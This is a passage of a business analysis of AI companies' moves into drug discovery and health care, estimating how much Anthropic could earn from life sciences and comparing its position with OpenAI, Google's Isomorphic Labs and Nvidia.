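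Rules account for some of the rest, and governments could change them without AI. Teslo points to Australia, where most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that clinics there start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. She also wants regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict a later benefit. Bone density can stand in for fractures, for example, but qualifying it as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. AI could help find such measurements, though she blames the bone density delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process.

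Faster early trials could also improve the AI models. Developers train most of them on cell and animal data, which are often a poor guide to what happens in people. Teslo argues that models need much more human data before they can predict which drugs will work, and that only trials can provide it. On this view, companies should run many small, quick studies in patients and use the results to choose better targets, instead of waiting for models so accurate that trials would only confirm their predictions.

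Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology, has been more cautious than its chief executive. When the company launched Claude for Life Sciences in 2025, he said that it was too early to judge AI-designed drugs and that even excellent designs would leave "90 steps" before a medicine reached the market, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*. He suggested looking for the first effects in certain rare diseases, where the balance of risk and benefit can justify a shorter development process. Anthropic's two muscular dystrophy programmes are for diseases of this kind.

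## How much money life sciences could bring Anthropic

Anthropic can make money from drug research before any medicine is approved, because its customers pay for Claude while they do the research. Nobody outside the company knows how much they pay. A rough estimate suggests that even a successful business selling to large drugmakers would add only a few per cent to Anthropic's current sales. Owning drugs could bring in more, but much later and with a high risk of failure.

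### Revenue, losses and computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
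| First | $4.731 billion | 132% | Loss of about $1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.555 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $16.956 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

The growth rate and loss for the first quarter come from subtracting other periods from Anthropic's published totals. Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, though revenue was still about 12 times that of a year earlier. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus not to expect comparable growth in future.

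Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term agreements, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and booked $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations, according to Rijo. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but this is a poor measure of its business because $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment for financing agreements (Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). The adjustment is large mainly because Anthropic's value has risen, which increased the value of notes that convert into its shares.

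Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. About $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that include a right to terminate or that start only if certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which is enough to pay the first year's bills, but after that it needs customers to keep spending more.

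Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who haven't made a long-term commitment, while its infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for years, even for capacity it doesn't use (Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

Press accounts of the prospectus give no revenue total for life sciences, so the size of this business is unknown. EconoTimes breaks revenue down only by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, they paid $26.3 billion for usage, or 79% of revenue, and $6.9 billion for subscriptions. Anthropic has a commercial team for health care and life sciences, led by Zubair Jandali, and presumably tracks the team's sales internally. About 250 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $10 million over 12 months, and some large drugmakers may be among them.

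### Ways to earn from drug research

Anthropic already uses the first three methods in the table. It doesn't appear to have announced plans for the other two.

| Source of income | When the money arrives | Who bears the risk | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Monthly or yearly | The customer, who pays whether or not Claude helps | In use |
| Payment for usage | As the customer uses Claude | The customer, though Anthropic loses income if usage falls | In use; most of its revenue |
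| Large company contracts | Over the life of the contract | Depends on how much spending the customer guarantees | In use; terms mostly undisclosed |
| Payments tied to a drug's progress or sales | At each stage of development, then after approval | Both, since Anthropic is paid only if the drug advances | No plan announced |
| Licensing or selling its own drug candidates | On signing, with more later if the drug succeeds | Anthropic until the deal, then mainly the buyer | No plan announced |

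#### Subscriptions, usage and contracts

Subscriptions alone won't make drug research a large business for Anthropic. Bristol Myers Squibb is giving Claude to more than 30,000 employees. At the list price of $100 a month for a premium Team seat, 30,000 seats would bring Anthropic $36 million a year, about 0.05% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. Bristol Myers Squibb has presumably negotiated its own terms, which neither company has published.

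Usage has more room to grow, because a customer pays more when Claude does longer jobs. Jandali said at the launch of Claude Science that Claude can "run the work", rather than just help with it, according to MedCity News. An agent that spends hours on an analysis uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question. In *BixBench3*, where models tried to reproduce published biology studies, an average attempt cost $43. If 100,000 scientists each ran one such analysis every working day, they would spend about $1 billion a year.

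A customer can also cut its usage at any time. Under a large contract, the customer may commit to a level of spending in advance, which would help Anthropic match its income to its computing bills. Drugmakers could be good candidates for such contracts because their projects last for years and they would have to recheck everything if they changed software partway through. But neither Bristol Myers Squibb nor Novo Nordisk has said how much it will spend on Claude or for how long.

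#### Payments tied to a drug's success

Biotech companies often license their discoveries in return for a payment on signing, further payments at agreed milestones (such as the start of phase 2), and a royalty on sales. An AI company could ask for similar terms when its model helps design a drug. Anthropic hasn't said whether it will receive anything if its six research partners' medicines succeed.

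Royalties would take a very long time to become a large source of revenue. Suppose Anthropic received 3% of the sales of each drug Claude helped design, and each approved drug had sales of $1 billion a year. One drug would bring in $30 million a year, so Anthropic would need 50 of them to earn $1.5 billion a year. The FDA approves only about 50 new drugs a year from all companies combined. At the industry's 8% success rate, Anthropic's partners would have to start human trials of about 625 candidates to get 50 approvals. The 3% is an assumption, and a supplier that did more of the work could ask for a larger share.

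Milestone payments arrive sooner, and a drug doesn't have to reach patients to earn the first of them. But they still depend on decisions Anthropic doesn't control. A partner may drop a promising drug because its priorities have changed or it has run out of money.

#### Anthropic's own drug candidates

If human trials and regulatory review take the usual time, Anthropic's muscular dystrophy antibody will go on sale around 2036 at the earliest. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would value $100 million received in 2036 at about $39 million today. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller, so the wait could be shorter, but the antibody could fail at any stage.

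Selling a candidate before approval would bring in money earlier. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront in 2023 for the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, about three years after Nimbus identified the compound and before phase 3 trials began. That was an exceptional price for a drug with good phase 2 results and a large market. A drug for a disease the industry neglects would normally sell for much less. The United States has also at times given developers of drugs for rare childhood diseases a voucher for faster review of another drug. Companies have sold these vouchers for around $100 million each, but Congress will decide whether the scheme still exists in the 2030s.

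Anthropic pays the costs in the meantime. Its preclinical work, done by outside laboratories and a small staff, is cheap for a company of its size. Human trials would cost far more, which is one reason to license or sell a drug before they begin.

### What a share of research spending would be worth

There is no figure for Anthropic's life sciences revenue, so the best available approach is to estimate how much drugmakers could plausibly pay. Novartis's Vas Narasimhan estimates that large drugmakers spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion.

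| Anthropic's share of drugmakers' research spending | Revenue per year | Compared with annualised third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $150–200 million | 0.2–0.3% |
| 1% | $1.5–2 billion | 2–3% |
| 3.4–4.5% | $6.8 billion | 10% |

The 1% figure is only illustrative. Anthropic could reach it if Claude saved drugmakers 10% of their research costs and Anthropic charged a tenth of the saving. It could also get there if 20 large companies each paid $75 million to $100 million, far above the $10 million threshold for Anthropic's largest customers. Neither seems impossible, but both would require drugmakers to use Claude much more heavily than any has publicly described.

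Even then, the income would be small compared with changes in Anthropic's main business. At 1%, drugmakers would pay $375 million to $500 million a quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Several things could change the estimate:

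- Much of the research budget pays for clinics, staff and manufacturing, which Claude can't replace. If only a quarter of the money goes on work that Claude could do, Anthropic would need 4% of that part to reach 1% of the whole.
- Narasimhan's figure covers only the big companies and only their research. Small biotechs would add to the total, as would drugmakers' spending on Claude in sales, manufacturing and administration.
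- The percentages fall as the rest of Anthropic grows. If its total revenue doubled, the same $1.5–2 billion from drugmakers would be just over 1% of it.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges, was 15% in the third quarter. If life sciences earned the same margin, revenue of $1.5 billion to $2 billion would produce an adjusted operating profit of $225 million to $300 million.

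AI suppliers could receive much larger payments if their models raised the success rate of clinical trials. Narasimhan said in June that AI could double the rate from 8% to 16%, The Decoder reports, but by November he expected 12%. At 12%, the same number of candidates would yield about 25 more medicines a year. Drugmakers now spend an average of $3 billion to $4 billion on research per approval, so those medicines would otherwise cost them $75 billion to $100 billion. If AI suppliers could charge a tenth of that, they would share $7.5 billion to $10 billion a year. But they would have to prove that their models caused the improvement, which could take a decade of trial results.

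### What drug software companies earn

Specialist software companies have earned modest sums from drug discovery. Schrödinger, which has sold software to chemists since the 1990s, took in about $180 million from software in 2024 but made a net loss of about $187 million, partly because it was also funding its own drug programmes. Certara, which sells software and services that simulate how a drug behaves in the body, had revenue of about $385 million, so the two companies together took in less in a year than Anthropic now does in four days.

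Schrödinger has also made money from owning part of a drug company. It helped found Nimbus in 2009, and its stake brought it about $147 million in 2023 from the sale of zasocitinib, almost as much as it earned from software that year. But the payment took well over a decade to arrive, and most stakes in young drug companies never pay nearly as much.

Veeva is a more encouraging comparison for Anthropic. It sells drug companies software for managing trials, regulatory documents and sales staff. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it had a net profit of about $700 million on revenue of about $2.7 billion, a level it took 18 years to reach. If Anthropic received 1% of large drugmakers' research spending, that would equal between half and three-quarters of Veeva's revenue that year. To get a tenth of its current income from drugmakers, Anthropic would need about two and a half times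 Veeva's revenue.

These comparisons may be too pessimistic, because software budgets may not limit what drugmakers pay for Claude. Drugmakers buy Schrödinger's programs for their chemists, but Claude could also do work they now pay medical writers, data analysts and outside contractors to do. They spend much more on wages and contractors' fees than on software. How much of that money reaches Anthropic will depend on how much checking the work still needs. Enveda, for instance, kept people in its review process even after Claude had cut the time by 89%.

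### Analysts' arguments about the commercial value

Results like Enveda's are the reason to expect early sales. Ellis-Taitt (2026) writes in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that big drugmakers can act on the partners' early gains without waiting for trial results. A company can measure within weeks whether Claude has shortened a document review, and buy more access to Claude if the saving exceeds the cost.

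Anthropic's existing customers have also sharply increased their spending. Before the prospectus came out, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that customers were spending 140% of what they had spent a year earlier, and at most 170%. Anthropic's own figure for September was about 900%. A drugmaker that matched this average would increase its spending from $1 million to $9 million in a year. But most of Anthropic's customers are in other industries, and a drugmaker may not find as much work for Claude as a software company does.

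Life sciences could also reduce Anthropic's dependence on programming, which PitchBook counts as a concentration risk. Investors might pay well for that. On its first day of trading, the stock market valued Anthropic at about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. At the same ratio, $1.5 billion to $2 billion of revenue from drugmakers would be worth $39 billion to $52 billion, about a hundred times the $400 million that Anthropic reportedly paid for Coefficient Bio. So a business that would be only 2–3% of revenue could still justify acquisitions and a laboratory.

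However, large drugmakers buy slowly. Bristol Myers Squibb at first promised only to evaluate Claude for research, and Novo Nordisk is starting with a few tasks. Long evaluations make sense when a mistake could spoil a trial or a regulatory application, but they delay revenue that Anthropic needs to cover its computing commitments.

Drugmakers also divide their spending among several suppliers, so even if AI succeeds in the industry, Anthropic would earn only part of the revenue. A drug may be worth billions, but Anthropic would struggle to charge in proportion to that value when a competitor will do the same analysis for a few dollars.

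Prices are already under pressure. Anthropic earned more in the third quarter despite its price cuts because customers used its models more. Cheaper models could also encourage scientists to run analyses they now consider too expensive, or drug companies might keep the saving. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back on Claude Code because of the cost. Forrester expects the stock market listing to force Anthropic to choose between pursuing new technology, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results for shareholders. Drug programmes that earn nothing for ten years would be an obvious cut if shareholders became impatient, although they cost little compared with computing.

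Anthropic could avoid the wait by buying a company that already sells medicines. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects one of the leading AI laboratories to buy a pharmaceutical company outright in 2027, Ellis-Taitt reports. Anthropic has the money, and a purchase would bring immediate income from approved drugs, along with staff who know how to run trials. It would also make Anthropic compete directly with the drugmakers that pay to use Claude.

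## How OpenAI, Google and Nvidia pursue the same market

Drugmakers can also get AI for research from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and several work with more than one of these companies. OpenAI is Anthropic's closest rival because it also charges for general models and for tools built around them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, backs Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs and earns more if they succeed. Nvidia sells the chips that run much of this work, so it earns money whichever AI company does best. Google and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic.

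### OpenAI's biology models and drug industry customers

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Science. Its first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The Allen Institute also works with Anthropic.

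OpenAI offers a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Since 5 October, it has charged $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Rosalind reads and $25 per million that it writes, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026).

Customers have to pass a safety review before they can use Rosalind, much as they do for Anthropic's Mythos models. But OpenAI has accepted applications from around the world since June, whereas Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. That helped OpenAI with European companies such as Novo Nordisk, which OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) names as a Rosalind customer.

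OpenAI's specialised model, Rosalind, is only slightly better than its general model, GPT-5.5, on most of OpenAI's own tests. In June, Rosalind scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry problems, compared with 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 63.2% on help with laboratory procedures, compared with 55.8%. OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench, a test of genetic data analysis. In the June results, accuracy on that test rose only from 20.4% to 21.6%, but the model used 31% fewer tokens. Together, these changes account for most of the advertised increase, and the lower token use saves money for customers who pay by the token.

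OpenAI also tested Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on RNA sequences that Dyno had never published. At predicting what a sequence does, Rosalind's best of ten submissions beat 95% of 57 earlier scores by human experts. At writing new sequences, it beat about 84%. But the best of ten human scores picked at random would, on average, beat about 91% of the others. By that standard, the prediction result is good and the writing result is unremarkable.

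Moderna has used OpenAI's models since 2023. The two companies have been working to speed up the development of personalised cancer vaccines, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. Speed is especially important for these vaccines because Moderna has to design one for each patient's tumour. Moderna and Merck's treatment succeeded in a phase 3 trial, but the trial began long before Rosalind existed, so its success is not evidence for the model.

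On 20 October, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose AI agents monitor studies, track development timelines and look for likely delays. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, reports that OpenAI didn't disclose the price and will add the team and its technology to Rosalind. The purchase takes OpenAI into managing drug programmes, much of which Claude did at Mithril Medicine. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any drug programmes of its own, which may reassure drugmakers who see Anthropic as a competitor.

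### ChatGPT Health and OpenAI's hospital business

OpenAI's largest advantage over Anthropic in health is its number of users. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), up from 230 million in January. These figures count everyone who asks a health question, not only users of the dedicated service, ChatGPT Health.

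ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that ChatGPT can, for example, compare a new blood test with earlier ones. OpenAI tested it with a small group from January and opened it to adults across the United States on 23 July. More than 70% of the testers' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health section, so ChatGPT can now use the connected records in any conversation if the user agrees. In mid-November the service was still available only in the United States, and OpenAI had announced Mac and Android versions without release dates, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

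The service is available on free and paid plans. OpenAI says it doesn't use connected records to train its models or target advertisements, so it must earn money from the service indirectly. At the July launch, paying users got a stronger model for health questions than free users. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) describes a broader aim of keeping people using ChatGPT and making it the place where they deal with whole industries, including health care. OpenAI's Fidji Simo gives a more public-spirited reason in *ChatGPT Health and what AI can do for a broken system*, writing that doctors have too little time and that patients and doctors were already turning to AI for help.

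Giving health advice to the public also exposes OpenAI to risks that a supplier of research software mostly avoids. A man in Florida has sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT's advice delayed his care for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung, and has asked a court to halt the service until independent evaluators find it safe. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that Ashley Alexander, who runs OpenAI's health products, responded that the company's latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should. If one in 1,000 of the 300 million users had an emergency in a given week, a 1% failure rate would still mean 3,000 missed emergencies.

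OpenAI sells a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to hospitals. Its first customers in January included AdventHealth, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Cedars-Sinai, according to AJMC (2026). On 16 November OpenAI added agents that operate a hospital's existing record system by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Physicians tested them on simulated inbox tasks, such as drafting instructions for a child's painkiller from the notes and weight records. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that reviewers rated 99% of 325 tasks clinically safe, or all but about three. The agent left its messages unsent and its notes unsigned, so a clinician could still catch errors.

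### Google and Isomorphic Labs

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet in 2021. The company built on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein structure predictor. Its current system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, also estimates how tightly a compound will bind to its target. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules fit into proteins. Isomorphic hasn't released the system, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

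Isomorphic works on drugs with partners instead of selling them software subscriptions. In its first two partnerships, announced in January 2024, Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million. The two could pay up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects reached agreed milestones, plus royalties on sales. The upfront payments were less than 3% of the potential total, excluding royalties. Anthropic hasn't announced a similar arrangement with any of its partners.

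Johnson & Johnson has since become a partner of Isomorphic Labs, and MSD, known as Merck in the United States, became one in November. MSD will combine its own data with Isomorphic's system to look for cancer drugs, according to *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026).

Isomorphic also owns drug programmes in cancer and immune diseases. It had not announced a human trial of any of its drugs by 17 November 2026, when it reported positive preclinical results and said it was still moving its first programmes towards trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The Next Web had prematurely written in April that Isomorphic's candidates were "now entering clinical trials". Hassabis had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

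Isomorphic's delay is a warning for Anthropic, whose first drug could enter trials in late 2028. After five years, Isomorphic was still doing preclinical work, even with experienced drugmakers as partners and some of the world's best protein models.

Investors don't seem discouraged. Isomorphic announced a $5 billion funding round in November, bringing its total from three rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Large drugmakers spend $3 billion to $4 billion on research per approved drug, so at that rate $7.7 billion would pay for about two drugs. The investors must expect Isomorphic to do much better than average, or to earn a lot from its partners' drugs.

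Google's DeepMind also introduced an AI Co-Clinician in 2026, in which agents support patients through their treatment while a doctor keeps authority over it. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, has left Google for Anthropic, The Decoder reports.

### Nvidia and the Eli Lilly laboratory

In January 2026, Nvidia and Eli Lilly announced a five-year, $1 billion partnership to build a drug discovery laboratory. The laboratory is in San Francisco, where life scientists will work with engineers and AI model builders. The companies were still building it at the end of August, according to *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026). Neither company appears to have credited the laboratory with a drug candidate by early December.

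The money averages $200 million a year, or about 0.1% of what large drugmakers spend on research. Nvidia can benefit even if the laboratory makes no profit, because Lilly and its competitors will want more chips if the laboratory shows that bigger biological models lead to better drug candidates.

With its new cluster, Bristol Myers Squibb became the latest of several large drugmakers to buy more computing power from Nvidia, according to *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer* (Pecci, 2026). In October, Nvidia also formed a partnership with Danaher, a maker of laboratory instruments, to promote more autonomous experiments (Robinson, 2026, *Danaher and NVIDIA Partner to Accelerate Autonomous Science*).

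Nvidia gives away some of its software for the same reason. 东方财富网's *英伟达携手医疗及生命科学企业 推进药物发现与精准癌症治疗* (2026) reported on 21 October that Nvidia and the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design had released RFD4-Proteina, an open model that generates and screens candidate proteins. In Anthropic's August tests, Claude used public design programs of this kind on Nvidia chips. A better free model could therefore help Anthropic, OpenAI and a drugmaker's own engineers, all of whom would need computers to run it.

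### Claude for Healthcare and Anthropic's position

Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January 2026, three days after OpenAI launched its hospital product. Anthropic's product is for hospitals, insurers and health software companies, and its terms let them use Claude with patient information under US privacy law. At launch, Anthropic added connectors that let Claude look up Medicare's coverage rules, standard diagnosis codes and the national register of healthcare providers. Anthropic included these connectors in its ordinary paid plans, as with its research products.

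One of the main uses is prior authorisation, in which an insurer has to approve a treatment before paying for it. Claude looks up the coverage rules, compares them with the patient's record and drafts a decision for the insurer's staff to review. A hospital can also use Claude to prepare the request, or to appeal if the insurer refuses, so Anthropic can earn money from both sides of a dispute. Faster paperwork would help patients waiting for treatment, but it could also lead insurers and hospitals to produce more of it.

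Anthropic also let paying subscribers in the United States connect their health records to Claude. ChatGPT Health is similar, but OpenAI offers it to free users too and has a far larger audience.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tools | Claude Science, Mythos models | GPT-Rosalind, Rosalind Workbench | AlphaFold; Isomorphic's system for partners | Chips, open biology models |
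| Own drugs | Preclinical | None announced | Preclinical, through Isomorphic | None announced |
| Consumer service | Health records in Claude | ChatGPT Health | Fitbit trackers and app | None |
| Drug company partners | Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk | Moderna, Amgen, Novo Nordisk | Novartis, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, MSD | Eli Lilly, Bristol Myers Squibb |
| Recent step | Mouse results for its first drug (October) | Agents for hospitals (November) | $5 billion for Isomorphic (November) | Protein design model (October) |

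Anthropic has the widest mix of businesses among these companies, since it sells research tools, serves hospitals and develops drugs within one company. Google has similar businesses, but it develops drugs through Isomorphic, a separate company with its own investors. That separation may make it easier for Google to sell AI and cloud computing to drugmakers that compete with Isomorphic.

### Why AI companies are moving into health together

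OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on programming for revenue, and both need new sources. Mills reports that several investors want to know how well such companies can sell to other industries once their shares are publicly traded. In August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was using talk of a bigger push into health care and biology to reassure investors before its listing. Google's and Nvidia's shares have traded for decades, so this explanation doesn't fit them, but both companies have reasons to want more demand for their computing.

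Health also gives AI companies customers who can find faults in their products. Drug researchers have long, difficult problems, laboratories where they can prove an answer wrong, and unpublished data that a model can't have memorised. OpenAI used Dyno's unpublished sequences for this reason, and uses private data to test how well its models help with laboratory work. In medicine, it works with hundreds of physicians in 60 countries who write realistic cases and define what a good answer should contain. A company that learns to handle such work reliably can probably sell the same abilities to banks and law firms.

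The companies are also reacting to one another. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and its hospital product the next day, Anthropic followed on 11 January, and Nvidia announced the Lilly laboratory that month. Some of the timing is due to the drug industry's largest investor conference, held in San Francisco every January.

#### The public image motive

Bettelheim wrote in Axios on 31 August 2026 that AI companies are also pursuing this market to improve their image. They have an image problem partly because Americans blame data centres for higher electricity bills and environmental damage, and a company that cures diseases is easier to like. Lloyd Price, the adviser on digital health mergers, told Axios that real medical advances could make the public see AI as an essential utility instead of a threat.

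But the companies were interested in medicine long before the opposition to data centres in 2026, so none of them could have started this work to calm it. Google launched a service for storing personal medical records in 2008 and closed it a few years later because too few people used it. Nvidia has sold a computing platform for medical imaging since 2018. Alphabet set up Isomorphic in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and Moderna became an OpenAI customer in 2023. Dario Amodei was a biophysicist before going into AI, and published his essay on AI and medicine in October 2024.

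Reputation is probably more a reason for the companies to publicise their health work than to do it. It could explain how much they talk about health now, since an early interest in biology doesn't require a chief executive to promise cures in a video for investors. But some of their recent spending does little for public relations. Few voters will ever hear of Orchestra Bio, and a model that only approved laboratories can use won't win many of them over.

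The strategy could also backfire. Bettelheim notes that AI is already making some health care more expensive, because software that records treatment more thoroughly can lead to larger bills. Americans tend to blame drug companies' profits for high prices, and an AI company that owned an expensive medicine would share that blame. Price described AI as "just a player on the field" and said he often hears people ask for a breakthrough that led directly to a drug.

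### What keeps customers and what lets them leave

In April, The Next Web judged that Anthropic wasn't yet embedded deeply enough in life sciences companies to have "sticky, high-margin revenue" from them. Anthropic has since signed agreements with Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk, which could change that. The most obvious reason for a drugmaker to stay is that its data is connected to Anthropic's products, and it won't want to set up all those connections again with a competitor for a small improvement.

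These ties don't stop customers from switching AI suppliers, because much of the work carries over. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 and that OpenAI and Google later adopted. OpenAI's new hospital plugins include one built on it. A connector that a drugmaker builds for Claude can therefore often work with ChatGPT after modest changes. Anthropic's skills are mostly written instructions and scripts, which another company's model can also read. Agents that use a screen and keyboard can work with a hospital's existing software without any special connection, which makes it easier for OpenAI to win a hospital's business and for a competitor to replace OpenAI there.

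Regulation also slows switching. When a company uses software to make medicines or to prepare evidence for a regulator, it generally has to show that the software works as intended and document the tests. Before replacing Claude, for example, Enveda would have to check that the new model still finds the problems in its manufacturing records. But a new version of Claude would require a similar check, and Anthropic has released three Fable models since June. A company retesting its system every few months can include a competitor's model in the same test.

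Habit may last longer than either of these. Scientists learn how to phrase a request and which mistakes to expect, and Anthropic is betting that those who use its discounted university seats will take these habits to their next job. OpenAI is making a similar bet with a free version of ChatGPT for eligible American clinicians. Patients have another reason to stay with ChatGPT, because they can connect their hospital records to another service but can't automatically transfer ChatGPT's memory of their earlier conversations.

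Large drugmakers seem determined not to depend on any single supplier. Novo Nordisk was using OpenAI's Rosalind by June 2026, renewed its partnership with Amazon's cloud business in August with a research centre in London (Robinson (2026), in *Novo Nordisk and AWS Partner on "AI Co-Innovation Hub"*), and announced its agreement with Anthropic in September. Its scientists can give two models the same question and compare the answers, and because prices are published per token, the company can also compare what each model costs.

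Drugmakers can leave Anthropic more easily than they can leave Isomorphic. A drugmaker can stop paying for Claude and keep the molecules it found, but a partner that leaves Isomorphic halfway through a project also loses the system that was designing its drug, and may have to negotiate over who owns the results. If Anthropic wants drugmakers to stay for ten years, sharing ownership of a promising drug would make it harder for them to leave than a software subscription does. Anthropic would then also have to wait for human trials, a stage Isomorphic has yet to reach.
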